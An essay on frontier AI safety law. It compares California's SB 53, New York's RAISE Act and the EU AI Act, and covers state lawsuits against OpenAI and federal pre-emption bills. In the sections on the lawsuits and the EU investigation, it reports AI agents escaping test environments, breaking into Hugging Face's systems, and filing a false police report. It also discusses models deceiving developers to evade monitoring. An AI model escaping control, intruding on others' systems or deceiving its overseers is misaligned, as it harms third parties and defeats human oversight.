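The problem is more urgent if the developer publishes the weights. The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but a model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Designation after release would come too late, so any useful check has to happen before publication.

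Legislators could require every developer, whatever its size, to test a model for the few abilities that could kill large numbers of people, and to publish the model's weights only if it finds none. Having to withhold the weights could ruin a small company with only one product. But its model would be as dangerous as the same model from Google, so its size is not a good reason to exempt it from this one duty.

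European law applies to foreign companies that supply the EU, but officials in the EU or California can't stop a laboratory in another country from publishing a dangerous model's weights. Rules for leading developers can still give defenders time to prepare. By the UK institute's measure, leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind the most capable models in hacking. If leading developers had to report a dangerous ability when they first found it, defenders would have roughly that long before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

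## How laws turn voluntary promises into duties

California and New York mostly require leading AI developers to keep their own promises. Both states took the safety frameworks that developers were already writing and added penalties for ignoring them. The EU relies on a similar document, but its regulator can also judge it inadequate.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

These laws require a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, and a public authority can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't. For example, a company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the company skipped the test to meet a release date, it would face only criticism under the Seoul commitments. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for breaking the framework, and up to another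 $1 million if the company falsely claimed to have done the test.

The text of SB 53 published by AGORA requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. None of the joint pledges gave a government regular reports on what happens inside the laboratories.

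The company that profits from releasing a model still decides how much risk other people should bear. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, but doesn't specify how likely that harm must be before a developer has to stop. A company could conclude that a 1% chance per year was acceptable, explain this in its framework and release the model legally. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect airliners to be designed so that a catastrophic system failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can measure the risks of AI that precisely, so a legislature would have little basis for choosing a number.

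The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have overruled a developer's judgment that a model's risk was reasonable, as courts do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that removed the ban and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

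### California, New York and the EU compared

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Publication | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Framework and model reports go to the Commission; the public gets summaries where these help to reduce risk |
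| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle serious risks | Nothing in the act; general employment law applies | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
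| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | European Commission |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

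New York copied much of California's wording but made some important changes. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security for model weights and internal use, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's new office can also write rules on reporting and publication. Large developers will fund the office, file a statement with it every two years and appear on its public list, which should make it easier to tell whom the law covers.

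California gives more protection to employees. A developer can't punish staff whose job is to deal with serious risks for telling the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections could be among the law's most useful provisions, because outsiders have so little access to the laboratories. But they don't cover an engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

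The penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have the basic duties, but neither act sets a fine for neglecting them. A state might still sue a smaller developer under a more general law.

The American fines are small for the largest developers. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might multiply the fine by the number of models or missed reports. California would still need 600 violations to match the maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The state laws probably depend more on companies' fear of embarrassment and on lawyers who don't want their clients to break the law, however small the fine.

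The EU's rules also cover more kinds of harm. CSIS notes that they include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American laws focus on mass casualties and very large financial losses.

### Why signing the European code is voluntary

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties briefly and in general terms. The code of practice turns them into specific steps, such as using independent evaluators in most cases and reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

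Signing the code is voluntary, but the act applies to a developer either way. A developer that signs can point to the code to show that it meets its obligations. One that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It still had to assess and reduce the risks of any model above the threshold that it released in Europe, so its refusal mainly affected how it would prove compliance.

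Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them and give the Commission an unredacted framework. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. That power is the clearest difference between the European and American laws. It also makes the Commission's judgment very important. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months.

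Borak reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led standards. The code already gives companies much of what they could want from such standards, because it lets them explain their own methods. If the industry could approve a standard by itself, the Commission would be less able to reject a poor explanation.

### Whether the law rewards vague policies

Companies that make the firmest promises can be penalized most by a duty to follow their own policies. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model scores above 60% on a test of hacking, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". Both models score 70%, and both companies continue training. Only the first developer has clearly broken its policy, so its lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording next time.

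The first public dispute about SB 53, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, depended on an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written and benefited from. Nolan (2026) reported that a violation could have led to millions of dollars in fines for OpenAI, but California appears to have announced no penalty over the release.

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Both state laws require a company to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but neither requires advance notice or approval. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

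Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the promise to pause from that policy. European law, however, seems to have pushed OpenAI to broaden its commitments, since its separate document for regulators again lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

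Separate documents can be sensible because regulators and researchers want different kinds of detail, but they also let a company limit the legally enforceable document to promises it can most easily keep. SB 53 limits this somewhat by prohibiting misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic couldn't legally lie about following its voluntary policy, but it might be able to abandon the policy openly without breaking the law.

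Whether the law caused any of the weaker wording is unclear. Anthropic blamed competition for its rewrite. Comparing many frameworks clause by clause, before and after January 2026, would give better evidence. Meanwhile, legislators could reduce the problem by letting a regulator set minimum contents for a framework, which Restrepo says the federal FRONTIER Act would do.

### California's suit against OpenAI

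On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in which its agents escaped from tests. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

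OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, since Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents, but it is a weaker defence of OpenAI's conduct, because a court can find a whole industry careless.

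The complaint's heading cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, rather than the penalty clause in SB 53. The state can still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts sometimes count each misled customer as a separate violation. If a court counted a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, far more than the penalties SB 53 is likely to produce.

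SB 53's definition of an incident may also not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in was serious and expensive, but OpenAI could plausibly argue that it met none of these conditions and that the 15-day deadline never applied.

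In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed the original bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The obvious improvement would be to require developers to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, even if no one is hurt.

The investigation before the suit suggests that a state can learn little if a company resists. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pennsylvania and 14 other states had demanded answers about the break-in in September. If the allegation is true, even a coalition of attorneys general with legal powers knew less about the incidents than OpenAI's staff. A court can order a company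 to hand over documents, but that may take months.

<br>

### The European investigation and the research exemption

The European Commission began by sending information requests soon after its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

Both companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. The act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes. The exclusion has a reasonable aim, which is to let universities, for example, try out ideas without a compliance department. If a court read the exclusion literally, it would also cover a company's internal hacking tests, even when the model being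 tested was more dangerous than any on sale.

The Commission has some good replies. The act requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that arise from development as well as from use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. If an escaped model was an early version of one that OpenAI later sold, or a variant of one already on sale, OpenAI may have had duties throughout. The research exclusion also doesn't apply to testing "in real world conditions". But the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

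The Commission's case therefore looks weakest for a model that a company never meant to release, such as one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their frameworks, although its reporting rule is narrow.

### Deception and liability without an AI law

Several states have sued OpenAI without relying on any law about frontier AI. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits that shared long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gave harmful advice and was addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI,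 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Consumer protection laws generally prohibit companies from misleading customers about things that matter to them, so a voluntary safety promise can easily become a legal problem. California, for example, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored when it was neither. The state can argue that this statement was misleading even if no statute requires secure testing.

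Deception law has the same weakness as a duty to follow one's own policy, because a company can avoid liability by promising less. A developer that disclosed that its test environment was insecure might not deceive anyone, but its agents could still break into a hospital's computers. SB 53 and deception law work better together, because a company that must describe its precautions under SB 53 can be punished under deception law for lying about them.

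Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or comfort, and a court can order the defendant to remove the hazard. California used it against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court interpreted public nuisance more narrowly in 2021 and overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's courts are more receptive to these claims, but OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem by isolating its tests and extending its monitoring. The state will have to show that the public is still at risk.

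The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents a legal version of the externality argument, that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Victims can also sue for negligence if they can show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. A developer's framework could help victims, because a company that ignored its own precautions would find it hard to argue that those precautions were unreasonable. Hugging Face has a fairly clear chain of events to show a court. But the family of someone killed by a biological weapon might never discover which model the attacker used, and no developer could fully compensate the victims of a large enough attack.

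A group of nonprofits is trying to use the courts to prevent harm. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, and asks for an injunction. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want to halt frontier development.

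Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits would have to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to count staff time it had diverted to opposing an insurer's policy as such a loss, so the nonprofits may be able to do the same. Even then, a judge would have to decide how far to restrict an entire industry under a law with no provisions on AI, and courts are better suited to ordering one company to secure its tests.

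### One national rule or many state laws

When federal and state law conflict, federal law wins. Congress can use this power of pre-emption to set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. The debate about AI is mostly over whether Congress should set a ceiling.

The strongest argument for a single federal law is that developers sell the same model everywhere. If California required a safeguard that changed how OpenAI trained its models, people in Texas would get the changed model too, although they can't vote for California's legislators. The federal government also has classified information about threats and specialist testers that most states lack. A single law would end the patchwork of state laws that Londono objects to.

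Supporters of state laws reply that Congress hasn't passed anything to replace them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". CSIS regards the states as test beds that can inform a federal law. For instance, if New York's 72-hour deadline produces hurried and useless reports, Congress can choose 15 days instead. A federal law that had set the wrong deadline in 2025 would be harder to correct.

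California's legislators accept the case for uniform rules, at least within their state. SB 53 overrides any rule on how developers manage catastrophic risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. It also offers a way to avoid duplication without federal pre-emption, because the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. New York's law contains a similar provision, but neither is much use until a suitable federal standard exists.

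The breadth of a pre-emption clause matters as much as its existence. A narrow clause might displace only state rules on frontier safety frameworks. It would save most startups little, because state rules on uses such as hiring and lending would stay in place. A clause covering every state law that affects AI could also block suits for deception or nuisance, leaving people with fewer protections than they had before AI laws existed.

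### Attempts to override state laws

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that November through the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. Many of the officials defending state authority are Republicans, as are most of the attorneys general now suing OpenAI, so the dispute is not simply between the parties.

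President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested using its own powers to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general opposed the idea (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

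An executive order can't repeal SB 53. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with existing federal law or violates the Constitution, for example by interfering too much with trade between states. The trade argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from other places. The threat to funding may have more effect, because a state can lose the money even if no court rules against its law.

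In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but the public might lose more from the end of SB 53 than it gained from the new law. The earlier Senate draft was more balanced because it would have overridden state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models.

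### The federal bills in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the same project.

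The FRONTIER Act would keep the state laws' method and strengthen it. Large developers would still write their own frameworks, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements and license the outside verifiers. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports, a much smaller role than that of California's attorney general, who now has the power to sue. According to Restrepo, the question of how to treat state laws has stalled federal AI policy for years.

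Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would move further away from rules that developers write for themselves. Under the framework described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on 7 October, federal experts would set measurable standards, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The government would decide how safe a model must be, which the state laws leave to the company. Open-source models would have their own standards. None of the framework's six principles mentions state law, and Londono responded to it by insisting on pre-emption.

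Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want something narrower, a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A House Democrat and a House Republican founded a caucus for small AI businesses in September, partly to give those businesses a say in a federal framework. The caucus could help startups more than relying on the investors and large companies that usually speak for them.

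No comprehensive federal law had passed by early December. Barmann noted in mid-November that one bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had declined to act before the elections and warned against smothering innovation. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

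Even with control of both houses, Democrats will need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The most likely deal is federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state laws. But Democrats have little reason to give up SB 53 for a weaker federal version. New York's law will take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.
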